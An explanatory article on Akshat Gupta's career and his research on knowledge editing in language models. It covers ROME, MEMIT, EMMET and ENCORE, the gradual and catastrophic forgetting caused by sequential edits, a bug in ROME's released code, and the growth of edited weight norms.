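# Akshat Gupta: Career and Research on Knowledge Editing in Language Models

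## Who is Akshat Gupta, and what is knowledge editing?

Akshat Gupta is a computer scientist who began a PhD at the University of California, Berkeley in August 2023. Gupta studies language models, which generate text by predicting one word or word fragment after another. The best-known papers by Gupta and co-authors are about knowledge editing, which means changing a specific fact that a trained model recalls, without retraining the whole model. These papers show that editing many facts one after another damages a model, and they examine the causes and ways to reduce the damage. Gupta has also written a smaller number of papers on testing and interpreting language models.

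### Education and posts

Gupta's background before knowledge editing was in engineering, physics, speech and finance. A CV from about the 2024–25 academic year lists a B.Tech in electrical engineering from the Indian Institute of Technology Mandi (2013 to 2017) and a master's in applied and engineering physics from the Technical University of Munich (2017 to 2020), with Gregory Eyink of Johns Hopkins University as thesis advisor. Gupta then did a second master's, in electrical and computer engineering, at Carnegie Mellon University from January 2020 to May 2021 under Alan W Black. Gupta was a teaching assistant on Carnegie Mellon's deep learning course and lectured there on transformers, the architecture behind most current language models.

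The two earliest papers on Gupta's CV come from his work with Black. Both are about recognising what a speaker wants in "low-resource" languages, which have little data available. Gupta led the first, at the ICASSP conference in 2021, and Hemant Yadav led the second, at Interspeech in 2022. Sai Krishna Rallabandi and Black co-authored both.

From June 2021 to August 2023 Gupta worked in JPMorgan's AI research group, largely on relation extraction, which uses software to identify how two things in a text are connected, such as a company and its chief executive. This work included REFinD, a dataset of such relations in financial text, which Simerjot Kaur, Gupta and colleagues presented at the SIGIR conference in 2023. *Method and system for automated public information discovery* (Gupta, Kaur and colleagues, June 2024), Gupta's first patent, describes an AI framework that finds and extracts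 information about public and private companies. Gupta's CV lists it as the only granted patent, alongside three applications, but that count is out of date. Patent Leaderboard, a site that tracks inventors, lists one of the three, on understanding financial documents, as issued on 8 April 2025. The other two applications concern unusual rejections of foreign exchange requests and the adaptation of social media text.

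Gupta's advisor at Berkeley is Gopala Anumanchipalli, who is a co-author on all the main editing papers. Gupta belongs to both the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research lab and the Berkeley Speech Group. Thomas Hartvigsen of the University of Virginia and Ahmed Alaa of Berkeley joined several of the later papers. Many of the other co-authors are students, some of whom Gupta advised. Among these students, Anurag Rao worked on the 2024 study of forgetting, Dev Sajnani on the mathematics that connects two editing methods, Maochuan Lu and Atahan Ozdemir on the growth of edited weights, and Xiaoyang Song, then at Columbia, on personality tests for language models. Several researchers are called Akshat Gupta, and co-authors and affiliation are the safest way to tell their papers apart.

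In March 2025, Gupta reported receiving an Outstanding Paper Award from the Knowledgeable Foundation Model workshop at AAAI 2025, a large AI conference. The announcement doesn't name the paper, but the list of accepted papers on the workshop's *Towards Knowledgeable Foundation Models* page includes only one that Gupta co-wrote. The winner was therefore almost certainly *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025), by Gupta, Fang and colleagues. It reports that the norm, or overall magnitude, of the weight matrices that editors rewrite keeps growing as edits accumulate.

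Gupta's current position is a little less certain. A copy of Gupta's home page saved in June 2026 has the description "a third-year PhD student", but its latest news item is from 20 August 2025, when the third year was just beginning. Another item records that Gupta started an internship at IBM Research on 19 May 2025. If Gupta has stayed at Berkeley, the fourth year began in autumn 2026.

### Changing one fact

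*Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (Gupta, Prateepamornkul et al., 2025), later published as *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization*, uses the false statement "The capital of Malaysia is Singapore" to explain what an editor does. Before the edit, a model given the words "The capital of Malaysia is" should continue with "Kuala Lumpur". Afterwards, it should continue with "Singapore", and the rest of its behaviour should stay the same. Researchers test editors on false statements because a model may already have partly learned a true one, so producing it would be weak evidence that the edit worked.

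In practical use, the edits would be true. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, give the usual reasons for wanting them: models keep recalling obsolete facts unless somebody updates them, companies may want to add specialised knowledge about their own products, and retraining a large model can be prohibitively expensive. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, add that even retrained models will always get some facts wrong, since they memorise their training data imperfectly. That is a good argument for editing. But if errors are inevitable and the world keeps changing, an editing method has to cope with thousands of corrections to the same model, and one successful edit about Malaysia is very little evidence that it can.

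Some researchers edit a model's knowledge by training a second network to predict the change in its weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Others leave the weights unchanged and route the corrected facts through separate parameters. Gupta's papers focus on locate-then-edit methods, which pick the layers thought to store a fact and rewrite one weight matrix in each.

A transformer passes each token (a word or a piece of one) through a stack of layers, and each layer adds two contributions to a running vector for that token. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small feed-forward network, or MLP, works on each token separately. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tried to locate facts in a model by disrupting its recall of them, then restoring it piece by piece to see which of these components mattered.

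Meng and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 1,000 factual statements. They then added random noise to the subject of each statement, which lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Next, they repeated the noisy run while restoring a single internal vector to its value from the original run, trying each layer and token in turn. Restoring one vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Around that position, MLPs had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers look up properties of a subject as the model processes the end of its name.

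ROME, or Rank-One Model Editing, was their test of that conclusion. If the facts really are there, rewriting one of those MLPs ought to change one. The method treats the second of the MLP's two weight matrices as a lookup table. The vector that goes in is the key and stands for the subject. The vector that comes out is the value, and it makes the model state the fact. For Malaysia the edit goes like this:

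1. Run the model on 50 short random texts that each end in "Malaysia", read off the vector entering the matrix at the last token of the name, and take the average. This is the key.
2. Search, by gradient descent, for an output vector that makes "Singapore" likely after "The capital of Malaysia is". The search also penalises any change in how the model continues "Malaysia is a", so that the country goes on being a country. This is the value, and so far no weight has changed.
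3. Change the matrix so that the key now produces the value.

The third step is where the mathematics comes in, and Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, put it in a convenient form. Let W₀ be the original matrix and Ŵ the edited one, let kₑ and vₑ be the new key and value, and let K₀ hold a large sample of keys whose outputs ought to stay put. ROME looks for the Ŵ that

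minimises ‖ŴK₀ − W₀K₀‖², subject to Ŵkₑ = vₑ.

The first half preserves what the matrix already does and the second half memorises the new fact. There is an exact solution, so this step needs no search:

Ŵ = W₀ + (vₑ − W₀kₑ) · kₑᵀC₀⁻¹ / (kₑᵀC₀⁻¹kₑ), where C₀ = K₀K₀ᵀ.

The bracket is the difference between the output the editor wants for Malaysia and the output the old matrix gives. The row of numbers after it aims the correction at Malaysia's key and away from directions the preserved keys share. The bracket is a column, and multiplying a column by a row gives a matrix of rank one, hence the name.

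Meng and colleagues built ROME to study how models store knowledge and never offered it as a tool for maintaining models. It edits one fact at a time, and each edit works in only one direction. For example, teaching a model that Malaysia's capital is Singapore does not teach it to complete "Singapore is the capital of" with "Malaysia", which takes a second edit.

MEMIT (Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer), from an overlapping team later in 2022, can edit many facts at once rather than only one. It finds keys and values in much the same way, but minimises the total error over old and new facts together instead of requiring each new key to map exactly to its value. A weight sets how much the old facts count. This problem also has an exact solution, for any number of new facts. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, which are layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model.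 It edits these layers from lowest to highest and recomputes the vectors at each stage, because a change in one layer alters the input to the next.

The two methods differ less than they appear to, according to a paper by Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli. The researchers removed the spreading across layers and had each method insert single facts into a single layer, using a repaired version of ROME. Both methods scored 92.34 out of 100 overall on GPT-J, and they were within a point of each other on Llama-2-7B, a newer model from Meta, so the choice of method hardly matters when editing a single fact.

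### Batches, sequences and scores

When many facts are being edited, the choice matters a great deal, and so does how they are inserted. Batched editing inserts several facts with a single update of the weights. Sequential editing makes edits one after another, each starting from the weights the last one left. The two can be combined, as Gupta and colleagues did in their 2025 paper on lifelong editing, where they inserted 10,000 facts in 100 successive batches of 100.

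In an early large test, Meng and colleagues gave GPT-J 10,000 facts to learn. MEMIT inserted them all at once, and the edited model then answered 96.7% of the test prompts correctly. ROME had to make 10,000 updates in a row. It ended at 21.0%, below the unedited model's 26.4%, and accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 27.0% to 0.9%. These results can be hard to read as a comparison of the two methods, because MEMIT changed each matrix once while ROME changed its matrix 10,000 times. Fine-tuning, which is ordinary further training on the new facts, also beat ROME, and Meng and colleagues thought this was probably because it applied its objective only once. But corrections in real use arrive over months, so any practical method has to work when edits are made sequentially.

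*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) still describes 10,000 updates of one edit each as the most challenging setting. The longest run in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) has 20,877 single edits.

Both of those papers use the same two datasets that researchers were using in 2022. The older one, zsRE, consists of true facts in question form, such as "Who was the architect of Villa Kampen?" The other is CounterFact, which Meng, Bau and colleagues built for the ROME paper. It contains 21,919 deliberately false statements, and its prompts are unfinished sentences ("Porto is a twin city of"). Gupta and colleagues preferred CounterFact in the forgetting study because facts edited into a model as questions often didn't carry over to sentences. When they made edits in zsRE's question form, confirmed that the edits had worked, and then gave the model the same facts as sentences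 to complete, it failed to produce the answer in about 70% of cases.

CounterFact comes with three scores, and nearly every paper in the field reports them.

- **Efficacy** is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, on the very prompt that the editor used.
- **Paraphrase** applies the same test to rewordings, for instance "Malaysia's capital city is".
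- **Neighborhood** checks for spillover. It takes similar subjects for which the old answer is true and counts how often the model still prefers that answer.

The MEMIT paper has a good example of the last of these. If an edit changes Michael Jordan's sport to baseball, the model should still say that Kobe Bryant and Magic Johnson played basketball. The Malaysia example doesn't work here because no other country has Kuala Lumpur as its capital.

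Researchers often combine the three scores in their harmonic mean, so that a method that does badly on one gets a low overall score. In Meng and colleagues' tests on GPT-J for the ROME paper, fine-tuning scored 100% on efficacy and 96.6% on paraphrase but 10.3% on neighborhood, because the edited model gave the new answer for almost everybody. Its overall score was 25.5, while ROME, with 99.9%, 99.1% and 78.9%, got 91.5.

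An edit counts as a success on efficacy if "Singapore" becomes more probable than "Kuala Lumpur", though some third word could still be the model's first choice. The zsRE test is stricter because the new answer must be the first choice, so scores from the two datasets are not comparable. On neighborhood, unedited GPT-J scores 83.0, so ROME's 78.9 is a modest loss, and most of the gap between 78.9 and 100 existed before editing.

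The three scores don't measure fluency, so many papers add generation entropy, which drops when a model starts repeating itself. But when Meng and colleagues asked 15 volunteers to compare texts from edited models, they rated ROME's as somewhat less fluent than those from a restrained form of fine-tuning, a difference the automatic measures had not detected. The three scores also cover only the edited fact and its surroundings. A model could do well on all three even if it had become worse at judging the sentiment of a film review or had lost an edit made two hundred updates earlier. In 2024, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli tested for both problems at regular intervals as they made more edits.

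## What happens when a model is edited many times?

The model gradually gets worse, and with ROME or MEMIT it can then fail suddenly. Gupta and colleagues described both stages in their forgetting study, released online in January 2024 and published in the Findings of ACL that August. In March 2024, Gupta traced ROME's most sudden failures to a mistake in its published code, but correcting the mistake did not stop the gradual decline.

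### The forgetting study

Gupta and colleagues edited GPT2-XL and GPT-J with four random samples of 1,000 CounterFact facts, inserting the facts one at a time into the same model. No subject appeared twice in a sample, so no edit needed to overwrite an earlier one. They measured efficacy, paraphrase and neighborhood on each new fact. About every ten edits, they also counted how many earlier edits the model had lost and tested it on four tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. The tasks, each with 200 test examples, were judging the sentiment of film reviews, spotting paraphrases, deciding whether one statement follows from another, and telling acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones.

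Two other methods, used as baselines, did badly. MEND, which relies on a second network, had erased all earlier edits and all four skills before the hundredth edit. A restrained form of fine-tuning added every new fact, but the model kept only a handful of the earlier ones at any time.

ROME looked much better at first. Nearly every new edit succeeded, and the model lost earlier ones slowly. But the neighborhood score fell steadily, which means edits were already affecting facts about other subjects. Then the model suddenly lost almost all its earlier edits, its scores on the four tasks dropped to zero, and new edits began to fail. This happened after about 100 edits in one sample and about 1,000, the full length of the run, in another. After that point, when GPT-J had to continue "The language used by people in Kentucky is", it repeated the word "Finnish" over and over.

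Gupta and colleagues called the slow stage gradual forgetting and the abrupt one catastrophic forgetting. In machine learning, "catastrophic forgetting" is an older term that usually means a network loses its ability to do one task while learning another. Gupta and colleagues used "forgetting" for lost abilities as well as lost facts. On one GPT-J sample, ROME had considerably reduced the model's performance on the four tasks well before the collapse.

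They also tested MEMIT one fact at a time. In the main sample, which they extended to 2,000 facts for GPT-J, that model collapsed after about 1,400 edits. Until then, it had lost roughly a third as many earlier facts as with ROME. GPT2-XL, the smaller model, lasted for about 4,000 MEMIT edits but lost the ability to detect paraphrases long before that, so the number of edits a model can take depends a lot on which abilities it still needs.

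Gu, Xu and colleagues were independently running similar tests at the same time. In *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024), they applied four editing methods to three models, using zsRE rather than CounterFact, and tracked performance on eight tasks, including arithmetic problems, summarisation and dialogue. With ROME, performance fluctuated but declined overall as edits accumulated. After one ROME edit to GPT-2 XL, 20% of the entries in the edited weight matrix had changed by more than 7.7% of their original value, and after 15 edits 72.8% had.

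Gu and colleagues proposed a remedy, which the forgetting study did not. Their method, RECT, keeps the 40% of entries in an update that change most in relative terms and sets the rest to zero. It retained over 94% of the editing performance and protected performance on most of the tasks, though not on sentiment analysis. They left open whether it would work over longer runs.

### Edits that break a model on their own

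To find out why the collapse was so abrupt, Gupta and colleagues measured how far the edited layer had moved from its original weights. The distance grew slowly with each edit, then jumped in a single step at the same point as the collapse. They explained that a transformer's layers are trained together, and each has to work with the output of the ones before it. If an editing method keeps changing one layer and leaves the others alone, they argued, that layer will eventually become incompatible with the rest.

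That explanation suits a slow decline, but a jump in one update could also mean that something was wrong with that particular fact. Gupta and colleagues therefore took the facts at which models had collapsed and inserted each as the first edit to a fresh model, which still broke. Adjusted for layer size, these edits moved the weights by an average of 3.339 × 10⁻⁴, about 400 times as much as normal edits (8.156 × 10⁻⁷). They named them disabling edits and concluded that they were "a fundamental limitation of ROME". With MEMIT, a fact that broke the model late in a sequence didn't do so when it came first, perhaps because MEMIT spreads each change over several layers.

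Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, independently found the same thing a month later and measured how common it was. They inserted each CounterFact fact separately into an unedited model with ROME, then computed the edited model's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. Unedited GPT-J has a perplexity of about 50 on their test sentences, and they counted anything above 1,000 as a collapse. 85 facts caused GPT-J to collapse, 77 did so for GPT-2 XL and 21 for Llama-2-7B. The worst of the edited GPT-J models scored 51.9% on a test of physical common sense, compared with 75.4% for the unedited model and 50% for guessing.

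These are small numbers in a dataset of 21,919 facts, but they fit the erratic timing in the forgetting study fairly well. If 85 facts can break GPT-J and the facts come in random order, the first of the 85 will appear at around the 255th edit on average. It could easily appear as early as the 100th, and a run would be unlikely to last for 1,000. This suggests that the collapse of a ROME-edited model had little to do with how many edits it had already received.

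Such failures were easy to miss because researchers mostly reported averages, which barely change when fewer than one edit in 200 fails this way, and because some of the usual measures don't detect a collapse at all. In one example from Yang and colleagues, an edit changed the maker of Motion, an Apple product, to Microsoft. The edited GPT-2 XL scored perfectly on leaving unrelated facts unchanged, and its text was not especially repetitive, but its perplexity was 6,275.

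They then pooled the 107 facts that had broken any of the three models and inserted them in sequence. MEMIT, whose single edits had not broken the models in Gupta's tests, broke both GPT-J and Llama-2-7B in fewer than 60 edits. GPT-2 XL did not break, but only 23 of the 107 edits worked. When ROME inserted 107 ordinary facts into Llama-2-7B, the model barely changed, and its perplexity rose only from 37.25 to 37.5. So the choice of facts mattered far more than their number, at least over a run this short, and it mattered for MEMIT as well.

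### A fault in the code

In *Rebuilding ROME* (March 2024), Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli withdrew the claim that disabling edits were a fundamental limitation of ROME. They had made 5,000 separate ROME edits and plotted the size of each weight change against the variety of words in the edited model's output. The CounterFact edits fell into two clusters, one with abnormally large weight changes, but the zsRE edits did not. They found no explanation in ROME's mathematics, so they examined the code that Meng and colleagues had released with the method.

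As published, ROME's exact solution adds this change to the original weight matrix:

Δ = (vₑ − W₀kₑ) · kₑᵀC₀⁻¹ / (kₑᵀC₀⁻¹kₑ).

Here kₑ is the key averaged over different random opening texts, which helps the edit to work in varied contexts. But the released code also computed a plain key, kₒ, from the prompt with nothing in front of it, and used it in two of the four places where the averaged key belonged:

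Δ(code) = (vₑ − W₀kₒ) · kₑᵀC₀⁻¹ / (kₑᵀC₀⁻¹kₒ).

For most facts, the two keys are similar and the substitution does little harm. It causes problems when the keys point in nearly unrelated directions, because the denominator is then close to zero.

The effect appears in a toy case where the matrix has two inputs and one output, and both weights are zero. C₀ is the identity matrix, so it drops out of the calculation. The edit should produce the value 1. The averaged key is (1, 0) and the plain key is (0.01, 1).

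- By the intended formula, the denominator is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1, and the new weights are (1, 0).
- By the code's formula, the denominator is 1 × 0.01 + 0 × 1 = 0.01, and the new weights are (100, 0).

The faulty update is a hundred times too large, yet it passes the test that researchers would normally apply. Multiplying (100, 0) by the plain key gives 100 × 0.01 = 1, the target value. The code's formula always maps the plain key to the new value, provided the denominator isn't zero, and testing the edit on its own prompt produces the plain key. ROME could therefore insert a fact successfully and ruin the model in the same step. The averaged key now produces 100 instead of 1, and any other input that points partly in the same direction is amplified in proportion.

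Gupta and colleagues tried two repairs. r-ROME uses the averaged key throughout, as the published derivation requires, and p-ROME uses the plain key throughout. They tested both on GPT-J with the same 5,000 CounterFact facts, first editing each fact into a fresh copy of the model and then editing all of them into one copy, one after another.

| GPT-J, 5,000 facts | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighborhood | Overall |
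|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original code, separate edits | 99.92 | 96.29 | 75.80 | 89.32 |
| r-ROME, separate edits | 99.74 | 99.09 | 80.62 | 92.22 |
| p-ROME, separate edits | 99.90 | 97.04 | 80.00 | 91.42 |
| Original code, in sequence | 62.43 | 59.12 | 52.05 | 57.53 |
| r-ROME, in sequence | 97.92 | 96.23 | 59.52 | 80.20 |
| p-ROME, in sequence | 99.94 | 94.05 | 52.57 | 75.64 |

The repair makes only a modest difference when edits are made separately, and it made practically none on GPT2-XL, where r-ROME scored 89.18 and the original code 89.35. The difference is much larger when edits are made in sequence, where r-ROME scored 80.20 and the original code 57.53. The scores are based on choices between two answers, so a model that chose at random would get about 50, not far below the original code's result. r-ROME's updates were also orders of magnitude smaller and grew smoothly, and the model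 kept its general abilities, which the original code had destroyed almost immediately.

This is good evidence that the code caused ROME's disabling edits, but it doesn't explain all catastrophic forgetting. MEMIT had also collapsed, after about 1,400 edits on GPT-J, and no single edit caused that collapse.

The fault was also in EasyEdit, a toolkit that bundles editing methods for other researchers. Both Yang and colleagues and Gu and colleagues had used it to run ROME. In a GitHub request titled *Incorporating Corrected Implementation of ROME in EasyEdit*, Gupta asked the toolkit's maintainers to adopt the corrected version. They agreed, and the r-ROME team submitted the code.

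### Why only some facts trigger the fault

The code had mixed the two keys in every edit, but *Rebuilding ROME* did not explain why only a few dozen facts did visible damage. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) had found the same mistake independently, and they also explained which facts caused the damage in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, later published as *The Fall of ROME*.

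They split the update into its numerator and denominator. For the facts that broke GPT-J, the denominator averaged 0.04, compared with 12.78 for ordinary facts. For GPT-2 XL, the averages were 0.04 and 9.60. The numerators differed by a factor of about two at most in these models, so nearly all the excess came from the small denominators, much as in the toy case.

In almost every edit that broke GPT-J or GPT-2 XL, the subject was a single token at the very start of the prompt. One such prompt was "Canada is a part of the", where the edit changed the answer from NATO to FIFA. By this pattern, "The capital of Malaysia is" would be safe to edit, because Malaysia is the fourth word.

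A token's position matters because the first token has no earlier ones for attention to draw on, so its vector develops differently. In GPT-2 XL, the vectors for the first tokens of different prompts cluster tightly. At the edited layer, they averaged 0.578 from the centre of their cluster, while those for later tokens averaged 13.895 from the centre of theirs. If the subject comes first in the prompt, its plain key falls in the first-token cluster, but its averaged key does not because it is computed with random texts before the subject. When Yang and colleagues put random text in front of the troublesome prompts, the plain keys moved back among the normal ones.

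The researchers checked the explanation on newer models. Editing in the facts that had broken the two GPT models did not break Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B or Llama-3-8B, apparently because their software automatically puts a special marker at the start of every input, so the subject is never the first token. When the researchers removed the marker, all three models collapsed. It is less clear why the first token's vector is so unusual. Its position code is part of the reason, since giving the first token the second token's code cut the average perplexity of the broken GPT-2 XL models from 19,878 to 1,398, but the same swap did not help GPT-J. The first-token explanation also doesn't cover the 21 facts that broke Llama-2-7B. Most of their subjects end in a full stop, as in "Clint Murchison, Jr."

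In the same paper, Yang and colleagues built their own corrected version of ROME, which, like r-ROME, uses the averaged key throughout. It stopped the collapses but often failed to insert the facts that had caused them. Efficacy is normally above 90%, but on those facts it was 5.19% for GPT-2 XL, 30.59% for GPT-J and 18.65% for Llama-2-7B.

The toy case also explains this. With the corrected weights (1, 0), the plain key (0.01, 1) produces only 0.01, a hundredth of the value the edit needs, so the model stays intact but keeps giving the old answer. This is consistent with r-ROME's 97.92% efficacy, because a random sample of 5,000 CounterFact facts would include only about 19 of the 85 that broke GPT-J, too few to change the average much.

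Yang and colleagues suggested adding random text before such prompts when using the model, to match how the edit was made. This raised efficacy to 100% on both GPT models and 91.27% on Llama-2-7B, but success on rewordings stayed between 17% and 33%. The remedy is also awkward, because someone asking an edited model about Canada is unlikely to know that the question should begin with random text.

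### The decline that remained

*Rebuilding ROME* says at one point that r-ROME allows large-scale sequential editing "without loss of performance". That is too strong, because according to the paper's limitations section, performance on other tasks still declines at scale and the updates keep growing.

The scores are consistent with the limitations section. r-ROME's neighborhood score was 80.62 after separate edits and 59.52 after 5,000 sequential edits. The model could still state almost all its new facts, but it had become much less reliable about neighboring subjects. Gupta and colleagues also found that, on prompts about those subjects, the average probability of the true answer went from 26 percentage points above that of the edited answer to only 0.16 points above it. Oversized updates can't explain this decline, because r-ROME had removed them.

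The results of Gu and colleagues suggest the same thing. ROME gradually degraded their models even though they used zsRE, in which neither Gupta's group nor Yang's found any disabling edits. They used the uncorrected code, so some of that damage may have come from mixing the keys in milder cases. But that can't explain why models still decline under r-ROME, which uses the corrected code. Gupta and colleagues attributed this remaining decline to "an inherent limitation of ROME" that they had not overcome.

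## Why does editing wear a model down, and can that be prevented?

According to Gupta's papers, editing wears a model down because the methods push each new fact further than necessary, and because the edited weight matrices keep growing until their output dominates the rest of the model. By limiting both, Gupta and co-authors made 10,000 edits to Llama-3 with little measurable loss of ability. In 2026, other researchers found that this remedy fails in a much longer run of edits, and some of their own methods have lasted longer.

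### What ROME and MEMIT have in common

In *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, Gupta and colleagues showed that ROME and MEMIT share a goal, which they called the preservation-memorization objective. An editor has to preserve old outputs while memorising new values, exactly in ROME's case and by a least-squares compromise in MEMIT's. With the keys of a batch in Kₑ and their values in Vₑ, MEMIT looks for the Ŵ that

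minimises λ‖ŴK₀ − W₀K₀‖² + ‖ŴKₑ − Vₑ‖²,

and the exact solution adds this change to the weights:

Δ = (Vₑ − W₀Kₑ)Kₑᵀ(λC₀ + KₑKₑᵀ)⁻¹.

A matrix with a single weight shows how ROME and MEMIT differ. Suppose the weight and the key are both 1, so the output is 1, and the target output is 3. Let the preservation term λC₀ also be 1. ROME changes the weight by 2, so the output becomes 3. MEMIT changes it by (3 − 1) × 1 / (1 + 1) = 1, so the output becomes only 2. A smaller λ would bring the output closer to 3 but change the outputs for old keys more.

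ROME's exact constraint had seemed to limit it to one fact at a time. Gupta and colleagues solved the same problem for a whole batch and called the result EMMET (Equality-constrained Mass Model Editing in a Transformer):

Δ = (Vₑ − W₀Kₑ)(KₑᵀC₀⁻¹Kₑ)⁻¹KₑᵀC₀⁻¹.

For a single fact, EMMET's formula is the same as ROME's. EMMET handled batches of up to 10,000 facts about as well as MEMIT. However, inverting the matrix in the middle of the formula was numerically unstable, so Gupta's team added 0.1 to each entry on its diagonal. This relaxes the exact constraint and makes EMMET's formula algebraically identical to MEMIT's with λ = 0.1, which may partly explain why the two perform so similarly.

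Yoon, Gupta and Anumanchipalli (2024) found in *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?* that inserting facts in one large batch can damage Llama-3 more than inserting the same number in smaller successive batches. Editing methods also compute C₀ in advance from a huge sample of keys, but C₀ has an inverse as long as the sample contains as many independent keys as a key has entries, which is only 6,400 for GPT2-XL. Gupta and co-authors reported in 2025 that less than 0.3% of the usual number of keys is enough in practice.

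### Two causes of the damage

None of this explained why edited models get worse. Gupta and colleagues took up that question in their 2025 paper on lifelong editing. Their remedy, according to the published title, is "better regularization", meaning limits on how far each edit can go. The figures below come from the paper's first version, dated February 2025.

They found a problem in each of the two main steps of an edit: the gradient descent that finds the value vector and the exact solution that changes the weights.

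The gradient descent search runs for too long. When Llama3-8B recalled facts from its original training, it gave the right answer an average probability of 0.49. After an edit, it gave the new answer 0.99 with EMMET, 0.77 with MEMIT and 0.75 with AlphaEdit, a 2024 method that restricts each change to directions meant to leave preserved knowledge untouched. A model that gives "Singapore" a probability near 1 is no more useful than one that merely ranks it first, and Gupta and colleagues suspected that the extra optimisation harmed the model's other abilities.

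The problem in the weight-changing step is that the norms of the edited matrices grow. A matrix's norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In Llama3-8B, both MEMIT and AlphaEdit rewrite one matrix in each of layers 4 to 8. After 10,000 edits, made in batches of 100, the norms of these matrices had grown to more than ten times their original size with MEMIT and about twice their original size with AlphaEdit. The layers on either side did not change.

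This matters because a transformer adds up the contributions of its layers. If a few contributions become much longer than the others, the sum points almost entirely in their direction. Gupta and colleagues ran the models on 30,000 Wikipedia examples and compared the length of each layer's contributions with the combined length across all layers. Layer 8's MLP accounted for 1% of the combined length in the unedited model, 7% after editing with AlphaEdit and almost 40% after MEMIT. With MEMIT, the five edited layers together accounted for 85%.

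They called this "importance hacking". A larger output helps an edited layer override the others, so the edit succeeds, but other tasks, such as judging a film review, may depend on the information it overrides. The forgetting study had suggested that an edited layer gradually becomes incompatible with the rest of the model, and norm growth explains how that could happen.

### ENCORE

Gupta and colleagues proposed a remedy for each problem. *Most-probable early stopping* ends the gradient descent once the new answer is the model's most probable output in every context used for the search, or up to a few steps later, depending on the model and method. When EMMET edited Llama3-8B, this lowered the average probability of the new answers from 0.99 to 0.61. It also reduced the time per edit by 39% to 76%, depending on the method and model.

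Against norm growth, they added a penalty, λₙ‖Ŵ − W₀‖², to MEMIT's objective. The exact solution only gains one term:

Δ = (Vₑ − W₀Kₑ)Kₑᵀ(λC₀ + KₑKₑᵀ + λₙI)⁻¹.

In the single-weight example, MEMIT changed the weight by 1. With a penalty of λₙ = 2, the change is (3 − 1) × 1 / (1 + 1 + 2) = 0.5.

MEMIT with both remedies is ENCORE (Early stopping and Norm-Constrained Robust knowledge Editing). These are the scores on Llama3-8B after 10,000 CounterFact edits:

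| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighborhood | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 49.7 | 49.3 | 51.3 | 50.1 |
| MEMIT + early stopping | 65.8 | 57.6 | 50.3 | 57.2 |
| MEMIT + norm penalty | 85.7 | 77.1 | 58.5 | 71.9 |
| ENCORE | 88.8 | 78.2 | 60.1 | 73.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 72.7 | 63.4 | 52.9 | 61.9 |
| AlphaEdit + early stopping | 88.4 | 82.1 | 56.5 | 72.8 |
| EMMET | 85.0 | 75.1 | 49.1 | 66.0 |
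| EMMET + early stopping | 93.0 | 86.1 | 55.7 | 74.4 |

MEMIT's score of 50.1 is no better than chance, so ENCORE's improvement over it is very large. Most of that improvement comes from the norm penalty. But EMMET with early stopping alone scored slightly higher than ENCORE, including on Llama-2-7B (77.4 compared with 76.0). It was also faster on Llama3-8B, taking 1.86 seconds per edit compared with ENCORE's 3.35.

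The case for ENCORE therefore depends on downstream performance, or how well the edited model still does ordinary language tasks. Gupta and colleagues tested this every 1,000 edits on six tasks, including the sentiment and paraphrase tests from the forgetting study and MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. ENCORE kept the average close to the unedited model's throughout, whereas early stopping had not improved EMMET's performance on these tasks. Each task had only 100 examples, however, so a drop of two or three points in the average could be noise or a real loss, and "without loss of downstream performance" means without a large loss.

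A norm penalty did not help EMMET, as it should have if norm growth were the general cause of the damage. When Gupta and colleagues added one to EMMET on Llama-2-7B, the best overall score they could get was 74.1, compared with 76.3 without it, and downstream performance got worse. A stronger penalty lowered the editing score further and left downstream performance about where it had been. AlphaEdit already has a norm penalty in its objective, and its weights still grew. The evidence that norm growth does the damage is therefore good for MEMIT but fairly weak for the other methods. Gupta and colleagues did not explain the difference.

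### A penalty that moves with the weights

Part of the answer may be that the penalty limits how far each batch of edits moves the weights, but not how far they move in total. The paper calls W₀ the original matrix and describes the penalty as acting on changes from the original weights, but the published formula can't work that way over a sequence of edits. If W₀ were always the matrix from before any editing, each new batch would start from there and erase the previous one, so W₀ has to be the latest matrix. A penalty measured from the original weights would also add a term that pulls the matrix back towards them, and the formula has no such term.

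When the single-weight edit is repeated, the penalty limits the total change only if it is measured from the original weight. If it is measured from the latest weight, the first change is 0.5, which takes the weight from 1 to 1.5. The second is (3 − 1.5) / 4 = 0.375, which takes it to 1.875, and with enough repetitions the weight gets as close to 3 as it would have without a penalty. If the penalty were measured from the original weight of 1, the second change would be only 0.125, and the weight would never pass 1.67.

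*Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* identifies a feedback loop that penalties on single steps can leave in place. For a simplified version of ROME's update, the matrix's norm obeys an exact rule:

‖Wₙ‖² = ‖Wₙ₋₁‖² + (‖new value‖² − ‖old value‖²) / ‖key‖².

The matrix grows whenever the new value vector is longer than the one it replaces. The researchers found that both vectors got longer as the matrix grew, but the new one lengthened faster. Each edit therefore enlarges the matrix, which lengthens the next new value vector, which enlarges the matrix again. They observed the resulting growth, which was roughly exponential, when they edited Llama-3 and GPT-J with MEMIT.

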